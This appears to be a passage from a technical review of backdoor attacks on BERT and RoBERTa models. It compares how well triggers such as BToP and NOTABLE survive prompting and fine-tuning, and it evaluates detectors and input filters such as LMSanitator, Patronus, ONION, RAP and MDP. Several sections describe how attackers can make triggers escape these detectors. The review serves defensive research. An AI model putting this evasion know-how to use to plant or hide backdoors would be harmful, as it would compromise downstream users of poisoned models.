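Another possible explanation is the number of trainable parameters. Zhao and colleagues favour this one because on RoBERTa-large their three attacks averaged 90.4% success after P-tuning and 58.8% after P-tuning v2. But prefix-tuning, like P-tuning v2, adds vectors at every layer, and POR remained fully effective after it in Kim and colleagues' tests. Those tests used RoBERTa-base. On the same model, Wei and colleagues found that POR had at least 98% success on five of six tasks after P-tuning v2. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the model and the attack as well as on how many parameters the user trains.

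### NOTABLE works without a prompt

Mei and colleagues provide the best evidence against a special role for prompts. They planted eight NOTABLE triggers (four letter fragments and four mathematical symbols) and then fine-tuned the model without a prompt. All eight worked on 100% of SST-2 sentences. The lowest success rate in the experiment was 98.5%, for "mn" on Twitter. NOTABLE's success rates with hand-written prompts were just as high.

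NOTABLE's loss acts only on predictions at [MASK], so according to the theory the attack should work better on classifiers that read [MASK], but the results here show no such advantage. This is probably because the poisoning changes the encoder, which computes the vectors at every position. If the trigger makes the encoder represent a text as strongly positive, the [CLS] vector may change along with the [MASK] vector, and a new classifier trained on ordinary reviews would then label the text positive.

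Rates this close to 100% could hide a real difference between the methods. Mei and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the target label for a classifier that has no label words. If they took whichever label each trigger produced, the result shows that the triggers are reliable, but not that the attacker can choose the label in advance.

Still, avoiding prompts doesn't reliably protect a user. NOTABLE remained almost perfectly effective after full training without a prompt, while NeuBA often did not, so the choice of attack can matter more than whether the user adds a prompt.

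### Automatic prompts and the conflict over BToP

Prompts also differ from one another. Besides hand-written prompts, Mei and colleagues tested automatic ones, for which a search algorithm picks real words.

| Task | BToP, hand-written | BToP, automatic | NOTABLE, hand-written | NOTABLE, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| BoolQ | 80.1% | 15.3% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
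| Twitter | 93.5% | 76.9% | 100% | 99.8% |

BToP's 15.3% success rate on BoolQ is only 6 percentage points above the 9.3% that Mei and colleagues measured for a clean model with a hand-written prompt. But Wei and colleagues found that, with soft prompts, BToP succeeded on at least 99.87% of BoolQ inputs.

The choice of model can't explain much of this. Mei and colleagues used the uncased version of BERT-base, which ignores capitalization, and Wei and colleagues included the cased version, on which BToP scored 99.87%.

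Part of the difference could come from the model's weights, which Wei and colleagues froze. Mei and colleagues describe retraining the model and don't mention freezing it. But BToP still reached 80.1% in their experiment with a hand-written prompt, so training the weights can't by itself explain the fall to 15.3%. The change of prompt must have contributed, either directly or by affecting how training changed the weights.

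The conflict between the two groups' results could come entirely from how they counted successes. Suppose that after training with an automatic prompt, all six BToP triggers still fully control the output, but five force "no" and one forces "yes". For every question, at least one trigger changes the label, so Wei and colleagues' measure gives 100%. If the attacker wants "yes" and the score is averaged over the six triggers, it is one in six, or about 17%. A score of 15.3% could therefore come from a backdoor that is almost gone or from one that is intact but mostly forces the label the attacker doesn't want. Mei and colleagues don't explain how they combined BToP's triggers, so we can't tell from their figures which is the case.

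The prompts also differed more than the names "automatic" and "soft" suggest. Wei and colleagues started from hand-written prompts and kept hand-picked label words. In their spam prompt, "Is it a spam? Answer: [MASK]", only the vectors for "Answer:" were trainable. An automatic search can produce much stranger templates, and some search methods also choose the label words. With different label words, the model could map the same target vector to a different label.

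Mei and colleagues explain the drop by saying that changing the prompt easily disturbs BToP's backdoor. Wei and colleagues' results show that the backdoor can keep working after such a change, at least when the model is frozen and the prompt stays close to a hand-written one. Reporting which label each trigger produced under each kind of prompt would show whether BToP had stopped working or only switched labels.

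### BadPrompt after retraining

Mei and colleagues also compared NOTABLE with BadPrompt, using RoBERTa-large and P-tuning-style trainable prompts. The success rates after retraining on clean data were as follows.

| Task | BadPrompt | NOTABLE |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.2% | 99.5% |
| BoolQ | 49.1% | 88.0% |
| Twitter | 65.9% | 99.9% |

In the original BadPrompt experiments, Cai and colleagues measured 99.2% on SST-2 with the same model and type of prompt. The fall to 60.2% is unsurprising, since they didn't design BadPrompt to survive further training. Mei and colleagues suggest that its triggers, which come from the original user's examples, lose their effect when the new task uses different words.

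The comparison shows that NOTABLE is better suited to an attacker who poisons a model before release. It doesn't show that soft prompts weaken backdoors in general, because NOTABLE still worked with the same kind of prompt. It also doesn't show the effect of freezing the pretrained model's weights, because Cai and colleagues' training objective includes those weights as well as the prompt.

### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

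Xu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that prompts themselves add a weakness. Their second attack, AToP, searches for phrases that already disrupt a clean model's predictions at [MASK]. It starts from random words and repeatedly swaps in ones that make the correct word less likely. The search uses 512 ordinary sentences per phrase and no data from the user's task.

The phrases were tested on few-shot classifiers built from RoBERTa-large, with three phrases tried on each input. The best set of five-word phrases changed an average of 49.9% of correct predictions across six tasks, compared with about 18% for random five-word phrases. Classifiers with hand-written templates were less vulnerable than those with templates that add only the mask token.

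For classifiers that read [CLS], Xu and colleagues searched for phrases that moved the [CLS] vector as far as possible. They could not reuse their [MASK] search, which suppresses the correct word in a cloze task, because [CLS] has no correct word. The five-word phrases they found changed about 9% of labels, compared with 7% for random phrases. Their three-word phrases changed slightly fewer labels than random ones.

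The two groups of classifiers had similar accuracy on clean text, so a difference in general quality is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because the search at [MASK] disrupts the same kind of prediction that the user's classifier later makes, while the search at [CLS] maximises movement in any direction, including directions that a later classifier might ignore. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that head-based classifiers are not vulnerable to triggers found in pretrained models. The test supports only the more cautious wording in their results section, that they have so far been unable to construct more successful triggers for these classifiers.

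Even random phrases changed more labels in prompted classifiers, about 18% compared with 7%, so part of these classifiers' weakness may be a general sensitivity to inserted text that is unrelated to the attacker's search.

The phrases found on RoBERTa-large also changed about 41% of labels in prompted classifiers built from BERT-large, so they don't depend entirely on one model's weights. Their effect shrank as the user trained on more examples, which fits the idea that a prompted classifier inherits this weakness from pretraining and gradually loses it.

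An attacker who plants a backdoor by training the model can set the [CLS] output directly and doesn't have to find a phrase that happens to disturb it. AToP therefore shows that prompts expose clean models to an extra attack, but it isn't evidence that prompts preserve planted backdoors better.

### What the plots of [MASK] and [CLS] can show

Xu and colleagues use two-dimensional plots of the model's vectors to explain why the triggers fail at [CLS]. In prompted classifiers, adding an AToP phrase clearly moved the mask token's vector, though less than a BToP trigger did. In head-based classifiers, adding a phrase barely moved the [CLS] vector, while fine-tuning moved it drastically. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts [CLS] so much that triggers found beforehand stop working.

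The plots for [MASK] compare texts with and without a trigger. Only the plot for [CLS] also compares the model before and after fine-tuning. The plots can't show that [CLS] drifts more than [MASK] during fine-tuning, because they don't show how far [MASK] drifts.

Wei and colleagues plotted the outputs of POR, a backdoor planted at [CLS], after training on 6,000 news stories. The outputs lay close to the target vector in the prompt-tuned model and far from it in the fully trained one. The plot uses t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but doesn't preserve long distances, so it doesn't show how far the vectors moved. Kim and colleagues report the same contrast for POR between parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning. Both results suggest that full training can move a [CLS] backdoor's output away from its target. There is no matching measurement for BToP at [MASK] under full training.

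### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only the output position or the adaptation method while keeping the attack, data and training budget the same. An experimenter could start with one poisoned model in which each trigger fixes both the [MASK] and the [CLS] output, and check that the two backdoors are equally strong before adaptation. Adapting copies of that model to the same task with the same examples would then allow four separate comparisons.

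| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| A new classifier at [MASK] and one at [CLS], all weights trained | The output position |
| A verbalizer and a new classifier, both at [MASK], all weights trained | The reuse of the pretrained word vectors |
| The same soft prompt and verbalizer, with the model frozen or fully trained | Freezing |
| Hand-written, automatic and soft prompts, with the same label words and all weights trained | The kind of prompt |

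A cloze-prompt classifier and a head-based one use the model's output at different positions and turn that output into a label in different ways. Training a new classifier on the output at [MASK] would separate the effects of these two differences.

The best learning rate for a soft prompt is usually far too high for training a whole model. Wei and colleagues trained their P-tuning prompts at 0.0001, ten times the rate that Xu and colleagues used to train all of RoBERTa-large. Running each method at several learning rates would show whether a difference in attack success comes from the method or from its settings.

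The size of the training set also matters. Of the comparisons between prompted and head-based classifiers, only Xu and colleagues' used few-shot prompted classifiers, and it involved no planted backdoor. The effect of cloze prompts on a planted backdoor is therefore least certain in the few-shot case, where these prompts are most useful.

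## Trials of detection by recovering the attacker's target vectors

A user who distrusts a downloaded model can check it for a backdoor before building a classifier on it. Two well-known tools that search for the trigger failed on the kinds of attack described so far. Wei and colleagues had more success with LMSanitator, which searches instead for the attacker's target vectors and doesn't require the trigger words.

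### Why searching for trigger words fails

A trigger search starts with a label, such as "positive", and looks for an addition that makes the model give nearly every input that label. With images, a program can change pixels gradually in the direction that raises the label's score. Words can't be changed gradually, because no word lies partway between "film" and "cf". The program could adjust a word's input vector instead, but the resulting vector usually doesn't match any real word.

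In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the model into an equivalent form that accepts a weighted mixture of words, so the search can gradually shift weight towards the trigger. Wei and colleagues tried PICCOLO on 12 models poisoned with POR, the attack that fixes the [CLS] output, with six triggers in each model. They added a news-topic classifier to each model and ran the search 20 times per model, five for each label. Only eight of the 240 runs converged, and they found inputs that happened to mislead the classifier, not true triggers.

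The test left out PICCOLO's last step, but that omission can't explain the failure, because the step only screens words the search has already found. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the loss. The loss has only a narrow dip around a true trigger, with peaks on all sides, so a search that starts elsewhere rarely reaches the dip.

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a text generator to rewrite nonsense sentences so that the suspect classifier changes its label. It then collects the words the generator added, keeps those that change the label of most inputs, and checks whether any produces an unusual vector inside the classifier. The method was 98.75% accurate in tests on 1,100 clean and backdoored classifiers.

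Mei and colleagues ran T-Miner on nine NOTABLE models and nine clean ones. It flagged one NOTABLE model and no clean ones, an accuracy of 55.6%, when calling every model clean would have scored 50%. They suspect that T-Miner's generator, which uses an older architecture, is a poor match for transformers such as BERT. But the classifiers that Azizi and colleagues tested included transformers. Model size may be a better explanation, since Wei and colleagues cite earlier tests in which T-Miner's accuracy on large transformers was also below 60%. The result is therefore weak evidence that NOTABLE is unusually hard to detect.

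Mei and colleagues also argue that trigger search doesn't work on prompted models because the output could be any word in the vocabulary. This is an obstacle with a newly downloaded model, since the defender doesn't know which word or vector the attacker wants. A user who has already chosen label words could limit the search to those. But PICCOLO failed in the POR test even with only four possible labels, so a smaller set of outputs isn't enough by itself.

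### What a trigger does to the output

LMSanitator relies on two observations about poisoned models. The first is that a trigger moves the output far from normal. Wei and colleagues inserted either a trigger or one of 200 ordinary words into a film-review sentence. The outputs for the ordinary words stayed close together, while those for the triggers were far away. The second is that different sentences with the same trigger produce nearly the same output. When the researchers added a trigger to 200 sentences, the previously scattered outputs clustered tightly.

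Zhao and colleagues, who developed the later detector Patronus, measured both effects in BERT with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors in unrelated directions. The outputs for a sentence with and without a trigger had a similarity of 0.97 in a clean model and 0.08 in a backdoored one. The outputs for different sentences that both contained triggers had a similarity of 0.65 in the clean model and 0.99 in the backdoored one.

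BToP should have the same effects on the mask representation, because its loss pulls every triggered sentence towards the same target vector.

### How the search works

The defender needs the model's weights and some ordinary text. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 Wikipedia sentences. The defender runs two frozen copies of the suspect model, giving one a plain sentence and the other the same sentence with seven trainable vectors inserted among its word vectors at a random position. Seven vectors can stand in for a trigger of up to about three words. The vectors don't have to match real words, because the defender only wants the output they produce.

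Write $F$ for the output with the inserted vectors and $G$ for the output without them. The distance loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\text{average of } \text{MSE}(F, G) \text{ over the sentences}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in two vectors. Because of the minus sign, reducing the loss pushes the two outputs apart.

The diversity loss, $\mathcal{L}_{div}$, makes the outputs for different sentences more similar. For each position in the output vector, it takes the values from a batch of 32 sentences and calculates their entropy. This entropy reaches its maximum of $\ln 32$, or about 3.466, when all the values are equal. The loss is the negative of the entropy, so it is lowest when every sentence gives the same output.

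An attacker usually plants several vectors, and the search could keep finding the same one. The path loss is meant to steer it away from the vectors $c_i$ that it has already found:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\max_i \text{MSE}(F, c_i)$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_D + \mathcal{L}_{div} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_P$. A search of BERT-base without the path loss found only two different vectors in 1,000 attempts, while a search with it found three in 53.

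The printed formula is odd, however, because it rewards distance from the farthest known vector rather than the nearest. Suppose the search has already found two opposite vectors made of 1s and -1s. Returning to either gives a maximum error of 4, while a new vector at right angles to both gives only 2, so the formula would favour the old vectors. It may be a misprint, or the other losses may contribute more to finding new vectors.

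Many attempts fail because the loss is nearly flat almost everywhere. On RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, the basic search succeeded in only about one attempt in 20. Wei and colleagues therefore changed the search to start with large steps and cut them to a hundredth of their size once it reaches a steep slope. They also repeated the search from different starting words, 30 times in their detection tests. Even without the change in step size, 30 independent attempts, each with a one-in-20 chance of success, would all fail on only about 21% of such models ($0.95^{30}$). With both changes, the search detected 77% to 80% of RoBERTa-large models with a single planted vector. More attempts should detect more of them, but would also raise the chance of a false alarm on a clean model.

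Two filters remove false positives. The first discards a result if any number in the inserted vectors is outside the range of the model's real word vectors, because extreme inputs can disrupt any model. The second discards results where the outputs moved far from normal but didn't converge, which also happens in clean models. By default, the second filter requires an entropy of at least 3.446, very close to the maximum. If any result passes both filters, LMSanitator flags the model. The 30 attempts took about 7 minutes for BERT-base and 16 minutes for RoBERTa-large on one consumer graphics card.

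### How often it detects a backdoor at [MASK]

For each of four models, Wei and colleagues tested the search at [MASK] on 30 clean versions and 30 poisoned with BToP.

| Model | Clean models flagged | Poisoned models missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 96.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 95.0% |
| BERT-large | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| BERT-base | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 100% |

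The search gave the correct result for 235 of these 240 models, or 97.9%. The paper's headline figure of 92.8% covers 960 models, including some with attacks on other outputs. Accuracy was 90.8% for attacks on [CLS] and 91.7% for an attack on all the ordinary tokens.

The [MASK] figures may overstate how well the search works, because Wei and colleagues first tuned its settings on five other BToP models of each type. The results for the other attacks are a better indication of how the search would perform against an unfamiliar one. Wei and colleagues also left out models in which the poisoning hadn't fully worked, so the test provides little evidence about weak backdoors.

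Half of the test models were poisoned, but the share on a public site is presumably far smaller. The search at [MASK] flagged 4 of 120 clean models, or 3.3%. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, there would be about 33 false alarms for every real one. A user who doesn't know which output an attacker might have chosen would also have to run the search at [CLS], which flagged 10% of clean models. A false alarm does little harm if the user can download another model, but an alarm is weak evidence that someone poisoned the first one.

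Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts on each of 42 poisoned models to recover as many target vectors as possible. This took 3 to 14 hours for the BERT and RoBERTa models. They found 239 of the 252 planted vectors, or 94.8%. They also found vectors that the attacker hadn't designed, which turned out to be blends of planted ones, such as the output when a text contains both "qt" and "pt".

### Checking each input by its signs

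A user who keeps a flagged model can compare its output for each input with the recovered vectors. The comparison uses only the signs of the numbers, which a trigger reproduces more reliably than their sizes. Write $F_n$ for the $n$th number in the output, $a_n$ for the $n$th number in the recovered vector, and $d$ for their length. The number of matches is

$$N_{\text{match}} = \sum_{n=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}\{\text{sign}(F_n) = \text{sign}(a_n)\}$$

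Each term is 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they don't. For example, if a recovered vector is (-0.9, -1.1, 1.0, 0.8), the output (-0.4, -0.7, 0.2, 1.5) matches its signs in all four positions, and (0.3, -0.2, 0.6, -0.1) matches in two.

LMSanitator treats an input as triggered if more than 80% of the signs match. It then deletes one word at a time and repeats the check, then tries longer runs of words if necessary. Once the match disappears, it classifies the remaining text. For example, "No reason to watch it cf." would lose "cf" and get its correct label. A clean input needs only the first comparison, which raised BERT-base's time for 1,000 inputs from 8.4 to 9.3 seconds.

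If the signs of a clean output were random, an average of 384 out of 768 would match, with a standard deviation of about 14. The threshold requires at least 615 matches, almost 17 standard deviations above the average. Wei and colleagues calculate the probability of reaching it by chance as $1.1 \times 10^{-66}$.

Ordinary sentences share much of their structure, so a trained model gives them fairly similar output vectors, and many of the numbers in those vectors usually have the same sign. In the clean BERT model that Zhao and colleagues measured, two ordinary sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.64. If the numbers followed a bell curve around zero, their signs would agree about 72% of the time. A target vector with the usual signs would therefore match clean inputs much more often than it would if outputs were random.

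Wei and colleagues also calculate this less favourable case. They estimate that an attacker who knew the usual signs could raise the agreement to at most 75%. The average would then be 576 matches, and about one clean input in 1,900 would pass the threshold (a probability of $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$). For a large model with 1,024 numbers, about one in 14,000 would pass.

Even this calculation assumes that the signs vary independently. If they varied together in groups of four, there would effectively be only 192 of them, and about 5% of clean inputs would pass the threshold. The measurements are more reassuring, with clean inputs typically matching on less than 70% of the signs and triggered inputs on more than 90%. In four cases that Wei and colleagues examined closely, LMSanitator lowered accuracy by an average of 0.075 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for ONION, a filter that deletes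 words that make a text less predictable.

### Attack success after the defence

The sign check stopped almost all BToP attacks on classifiers with a frozen model and a soft prompt. The attacks' success rate fell below 1% in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions were on Enron spam.

| Model | Enron spam, no defence | Enron spam, with defence | Highest rate on the other five tasks, with defence |
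|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 76.33% | 26.69% | 0.18% |
| RoBERTa-base | 90.03% | 0.74% | 0.57% |
| BERT-large | 87.51% | 1.28% | 0.27% |
| BERT-base | 91.81% | 0.00% | 0.05% |

Wei and colleagues don't explain the 26.69%. Before the defence, the attack on Enron spam also worked least well on RoBERTa-large. Some triggers may have moved an email's output far enough to change the label but not far enough to match 80% of the signs. Such weak triggers would fail more often, but the sign check would also miss them more often.

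The defence did less well against attacks on [CLS]. The highest remaining rate was 37.13%, for NeuBA on BERT-base with star ratings.

These figures all show the best case, because Wei and colleagues manually added any target vectors the search had missed, then tested the sign check. They justify this by saying that a real attacker wouldn't know which vectors the defender had found. But the attacker in their threat model can query the finished classifier. Someone with six triggers could try each of them and use one that still worked, so a single missed vector could be enough. This is less likely because the search found most vectors, but the table doesn't measure the risk.

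### Fine-tuned models and anchor words

The sign check relies on the model's weights staying frozen, as they do in prompt-tuning, because full training can move the triggered output away from the recovered vector. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes defences of this kind ineffective. Their objection applies to the sign check but not to the initial search, which examines the downloaded weights before the user trains anything.

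A user who fine-tunes the whole model could also keep an unmodified copy and pass each input through it first. The copy would still produce the original output for a trigger, even if fine-tuning had changed the classifier's output. Wei and colleagues describe this option but prefer the faster check, because running two RoBERTa-large models took 42.3 seconds per 1,000 inputs instead of 19.2. The extra time could be worth it for few-shot users, who often train all the weights and may not have many inputs to classify.

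Nobody has reported testing LMSanitator on NOTABLE or any other attack that uses anchor words. A NOTABLE trigger probably moves the mask representation far from normal on many texts, since it has to change the predicted word, but different texts with the trigger may not converge on one point. If training gave all of them exactly the same word probabilities, their outputs would be almost the same, and the search might find them. But NOTABLE's loss can also be low when the outputs vary, as long as the anchor words get high probabilities. LMSanitator's entropy filter accepts only very tight clusters, so it could discard a real NOTABLE backdoor as a false positive.

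### Hiding the backdoor makes it less reliable

An attacker who knows about LMSanitator can try to make triggered outputs less uniform or less unusual. But the more these outputs vary, the less reliably a trigger produces one particular label.

Wei and colleagues measured this trade-off by training BToP to scatter its outputs on RoBERTa-base. The search detected 93% of the poisoned models when a trigger produced its usual label on 91% of news stories, and 63% when it did so on only 52%. The search missed every model once the trigger's reliability fell to 14%, but at that point trying all six triggers changed the label only 32% of the time. The models' clean accuracy had also dropped, which could discourage people from using them. A second method, which made triggered outputs look more like normal ones, never reduced detection of BToP below 77%. These tests cover only two ways to evade detection,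 so they don't prove that every attacker has to give up this much control.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The Patronus detector shows that searching for trigger words can work after all if the search has a better objective than a label. Zhao and colleagues search for several words at once, looking for words that move sentences far from their normal outputs, give different sentences nearly the same output, and produce outputs that differ from those of the other words. At each step, they use the gradient to find the most promising replacement word in the vocabulary. A word counts as a trigger if its outputs have a cosine similarity below 0.4 with normal outputs and above 0.9 with each other.

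Patronus missed only one of 436 models poisoned with NeuBA or POR, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. It flagged none of 15 clean models, but that sample is small enough that the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 18%. After five rounds of searching, it had found at least 98.9% of the triggers that were short fragments, such as "dh", but only 77% to 86% of those that were whole words, such as "Riemann". The defender also has to search for both kinds, because a search for whole words missed every POR-poisoned model whose triggers were fragments.

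Zhao and colleagues report that Patronus found more triggers than LMSanitator, but they rebuilt LMSanitator to search for words instead of output vectors, so they didn't compare Patronus with the original method. They also didn't test any attack on the [MASK] output. Patronus could in principle read that output instead, and BToP's triggers should have the properties it looks for.

Two other recent detectors are less relevant to BToP and NOTABLE. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls TABDet "task-agnostic" because one detector works on models for different tasks, not because it looks for task-agnostic backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents UNMASK, which looks for input tokens that strongly affect the model's answer when masked and seem unrelated to the surrounding text. Across 40 combinations of attack,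 model and other settings, it detected an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs with a 5% false-alarm rate. The study tested only diffusion models, but the same idea might work for BERT if the detector masked each word of a review in turn and measured how much the prediction at the template's own [MASK] changed.

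## Trials of input filters and model repair

LMSanitator's sign check works only after a search has recovered the attacker's target vectors. Other filters test the text of each input and don't need these vectors. ONION deletes words that don't fit their context, while RAP and MDP change the text slightly and measure how the prediction changes. A user can also try to repair the model so that the trigger stops working, but most repair methods need more clean data than a few-shot user has.

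### Deleting words that don't fit

A fragment such as "cf" makes a sentence less fluent. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, measure fluency with perplexity, which is higher the harder a language model finds it to predict a text's words. They use GPT-2, a model that predicts each word from the words before it. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$, that word's suspicion score is

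$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. The user tunes the threshold on clean labelled examples, making it as low as possible without hurting accuracy. In one film-review sentence, ONION deleted the trigger "mn" and the ordinary word "screen", whose removal didn't affect the label.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on 912 triggered SST-2 sentences with a BERT classifier that had a rare-word backdoor. ONION missed the trigger in 222 sentences, and the attack worked on all of them. When ONION did delete the trigger, the classifier still gave 18% of the sentences the attacker's label, probably in part through ordinary mistakes. Overall, ONION reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 38%.

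The filter was less effective when the backdoored model had first been fine-tuned on clean data, cutting attack success only from 99.9% to 62.7%. GPT-2's scores don't depend on the classifier, so the difference may come from the threshold, which the user tunes to the classifier's accuracy.

### ONION-style filtering on BToP

Xu and colleagues simplified ONION so that it needs no validation examples, which suits few-shot users. Their version deletes a word if doing so lowers the perplexity at all. Wei and colleagues later tested the same version on a frozen model.

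| Task | Model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 99.6% | 87.9% | 5.0 points |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 79.7% | 2.5 points |
| RTE (inference) | RoBERTa-base, frozen | 100% | 35.7% | 1.6 points |

The high rates in the first two rows are partly due to BToP's six attempts per input. ONION deleted about 76% of triggers in Qi and colleagues' SST-2 test. If it deletes each trigger independently at the same rate here, and three of the six triggers lead to the wrong label, at least one of those three survives in $1 - 0.76^3$, or about 56%, of sentences. The measured rate is higher, at 79.7%, even though a filter without a threshold should delete more triggers, so the repeated attempts probably do not fully explain it.

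The trigger's position may also affect how well the filter works. Xu and colleagues always put the trigger at one end of the user's text. If it comes first and the filter receives only that text, GPT-2 has no earlier words to use when scoring it.

The same filter cut the success rate of AToP, the attack that uses phrases found in a clean model, to between 8.4% and 19.5%. Those phrases are three or five words long, and deleting one word may break them. A BToP trigger is a single token, so the filter either removes it or leaves it intact.

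It's hard to say why filtering worked so much better on RTE, because Wei and colleagues used a different model, task and set of triggers, and froze the weights. Their result does show that the filter can work better against BToP than it did in Xu and colleagues' tests.

An attacker can also insert more than one trigger. Chen and colleagues found that ONION restored models backdoored with BadPre to their normal accuracy when each sentence had one trigger word, but missed most sentences with two triggers side by side. Deleting either word leaves the other, so the text still reads oddly and the perplexity falls less. Xu and colleagues didn't test this with BToP.

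Some newer attacks escape the filter by avoiding odd words or by other means. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that in tests on news topics, two attacks, Sleeper and Paraesthesia, still succeeded at least 98% of the time against ONION. The success rate of a third, CBA, fell to between 26% and 50%. These attacks target large language models, not the output at [MASK].

### Long and noisy texts

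Mei and colleagues tested ONION against NOTABLE at several thresholds and reported the lowest attack success rate for each dataset: 29.7% on SST-2, 91.5% on Twitter and 100% on IMDB. Repeated attempts can't explain these rates, because NOTABLE's default attack has only one trigger.

Mei and colleagues blame the length of IMDB reviews and the many nonsense words in tweets. Length matters because perplexity depends on the average surprise per word:

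$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(w_i \mid \text{earlier words})\right)$$

Suppose ordinary words have an average surprise of 4 and the trigger has a surprise of 14. Deleting the trigger from a sentence with 15 other words lowers the perplexity from about 102 to 55. In a review with 200 other words, the same deletion lowers it only from about 57 to 55. A threshold that suits short sentences would miss the trigger in the review.

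However, the scores of ordinary words shrink in the same way, so a lower threshold could compensate for length. Mei and colleagues don't list the thresholds they tried, so it is unclear whether ONION fails on IMDB reviews at every threshold or only at unsuitable ones. Long reviews are also harder to filter because they contain more names and misspellings, which could score higher than the trigger.

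Noisy text can hide a nonsense trigger from the filter because many of the surrounding words look just as odd. On another set of tweets, though, Qi and colleagues still used the filter to cut the success rate of a rare-word attack on BERT from 100% to 52.7%.

### Adding a word to test the prediction

A strong trigger makes the classifier ignore the rest of the text. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this to detect triggered inputs. The defender trains the input vector of a rare word so that adding the word noticeably lowers the classifier's confidence on clean texts. The defender then adds the word to each new input and measures the change in confidence, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes. For example, a clean review's probability of being positive might fall from 0.90 to 0.70, while a triggered review's falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. The smaller change suggests a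 trigger, so the filter rejects that input.

RAP barely affected NOTABLE, whose lowest success rates at any threshold were 98.8% on SST-2, 90.8% on IMDB and 89.5% on Twitter. Mei and colleagues suggest that a prompted model spreads its prediction over the whole vocabulary, so an added word shifts the prediction on triggered inputs less. This explanation is incomplete because RAP identifies triggered inputs by their small shift. The spread could cause the failure only if it also reduced the shift on clean inputs, making the two kinds of input hard to distinguish. The user can also remove the rest of the vocabulary from the comparison by rescaling the probabilities of the label words alone.

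RAP should in theory work against BToP, because BToP's triggers largely override the surrounding words. Xu and colleagues tested only the ONION-style filter, so their results don't show whether RAP works in practice.

### How MDP compares masked texts

MDP (masking-differential prompting) filters inputs to few-shot classifiers that use cloze prompts. It relies on the fact that hiding the trigger changes the prediction far more than hiding an ordinary word. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* uses the labelled examples to measure this change.

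The defender first runs each few-shot example through the prompt and stores the probability the model assigns to each vocabulary word at [MASK]. These stored predictions are called distributional anchors and are unrelated to NOTABLE's anchor words. With two classes and 16 examples per class, the defender stores 32 anchors.

For a new input, the defender measures how far its prediction $k$ is from each stored prediction $a$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

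$$D_{\text{KL}}(k \,\|\, a) = \sum_{v \in V} k_v \log \frac{k_v}{a_v}$$

The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. The defender then replaces a random fifth of the input's words with masks, recalculates all 32 distances, and checks whether the stored examples are still in the same order from nearest to farthest. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 if the order is unchanged to -1 if it is reversed.

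Suppose there are only three stored examples, and a triggered review's distances from them are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5. Masking an ordinary word changes the distances to 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4, which keeps their order, so the rank correlation is 1. Masking the trigger changes them to 1.6, 0.7 and 0.4, which reverses their order, so the correlation is -1. The defender repeats the random masking 50 times. If ten of those trials mask the trigger, the standard deviation of the correlations is 0.8. For a clean review whose order never changes, it is zero.

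MDP flags an input if this variation exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets so that about 5% of the clean training examples would be wrongly flagged. With 32 examples, that is only one or two, so a single unusual example can move the threshold. The defender can also train the prompt to give similar predictions for clean text with and without masks, which should make triggered inputs easier to detect.

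### The trade-off in MDP's theorem

The paper proves that an attacker faces a trade-off between making the trigger strong and avoiding detection. The proof covers a much simpler setting with one stored example, a vocabulary of two words ("+" and "−"), and a text of $n$ tokens, one of which is the trigger. The attacker wants the model to output "+", and the filter masks one token at a time.

Write $\kappa^+$ for the probability of "+" while the trigger is visible and $\kappa^-$ for its probability when a mask hides the trigger. Let $h(p)$ be the KL divergence from the stored example when "+" has probability $p$. To avoid detection at threshold $\gamma$, the attack must satisfy

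$$|h(\kappa^+) - h(\kappa^-)| \leq \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\gamma$$

This means the trigger must not move the prediction too far from what it would be without the trigger. The formula follows from masking each token in turn, which gives $n-1$ results with the trigger visible and one with it masked. Their standard deviation is the gap between the two divergences multiplied by $\sqrt{n-1}/n$.

Suppose a stored example gives "+" a probability of 0.1, and a trigger raises the probability of "+" for a ten-token review from 0.2 to 0.9. The review's divergence from the stored example then rises from about 0.06 to 2.54, using base-2 logarithms. The standard deviation is about 0.74, so a threshold of 0.5 catches the attack. If an attacker weakened the trigger so that the probability reached only 0.6, the standard deviation would fall to 0.31 and the attack would escape detection, but "+" would be the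 more likely output by only a narrow margin. A threshold below 0.20 would catch every trigger that produces "+", because even a probability just above 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.20.

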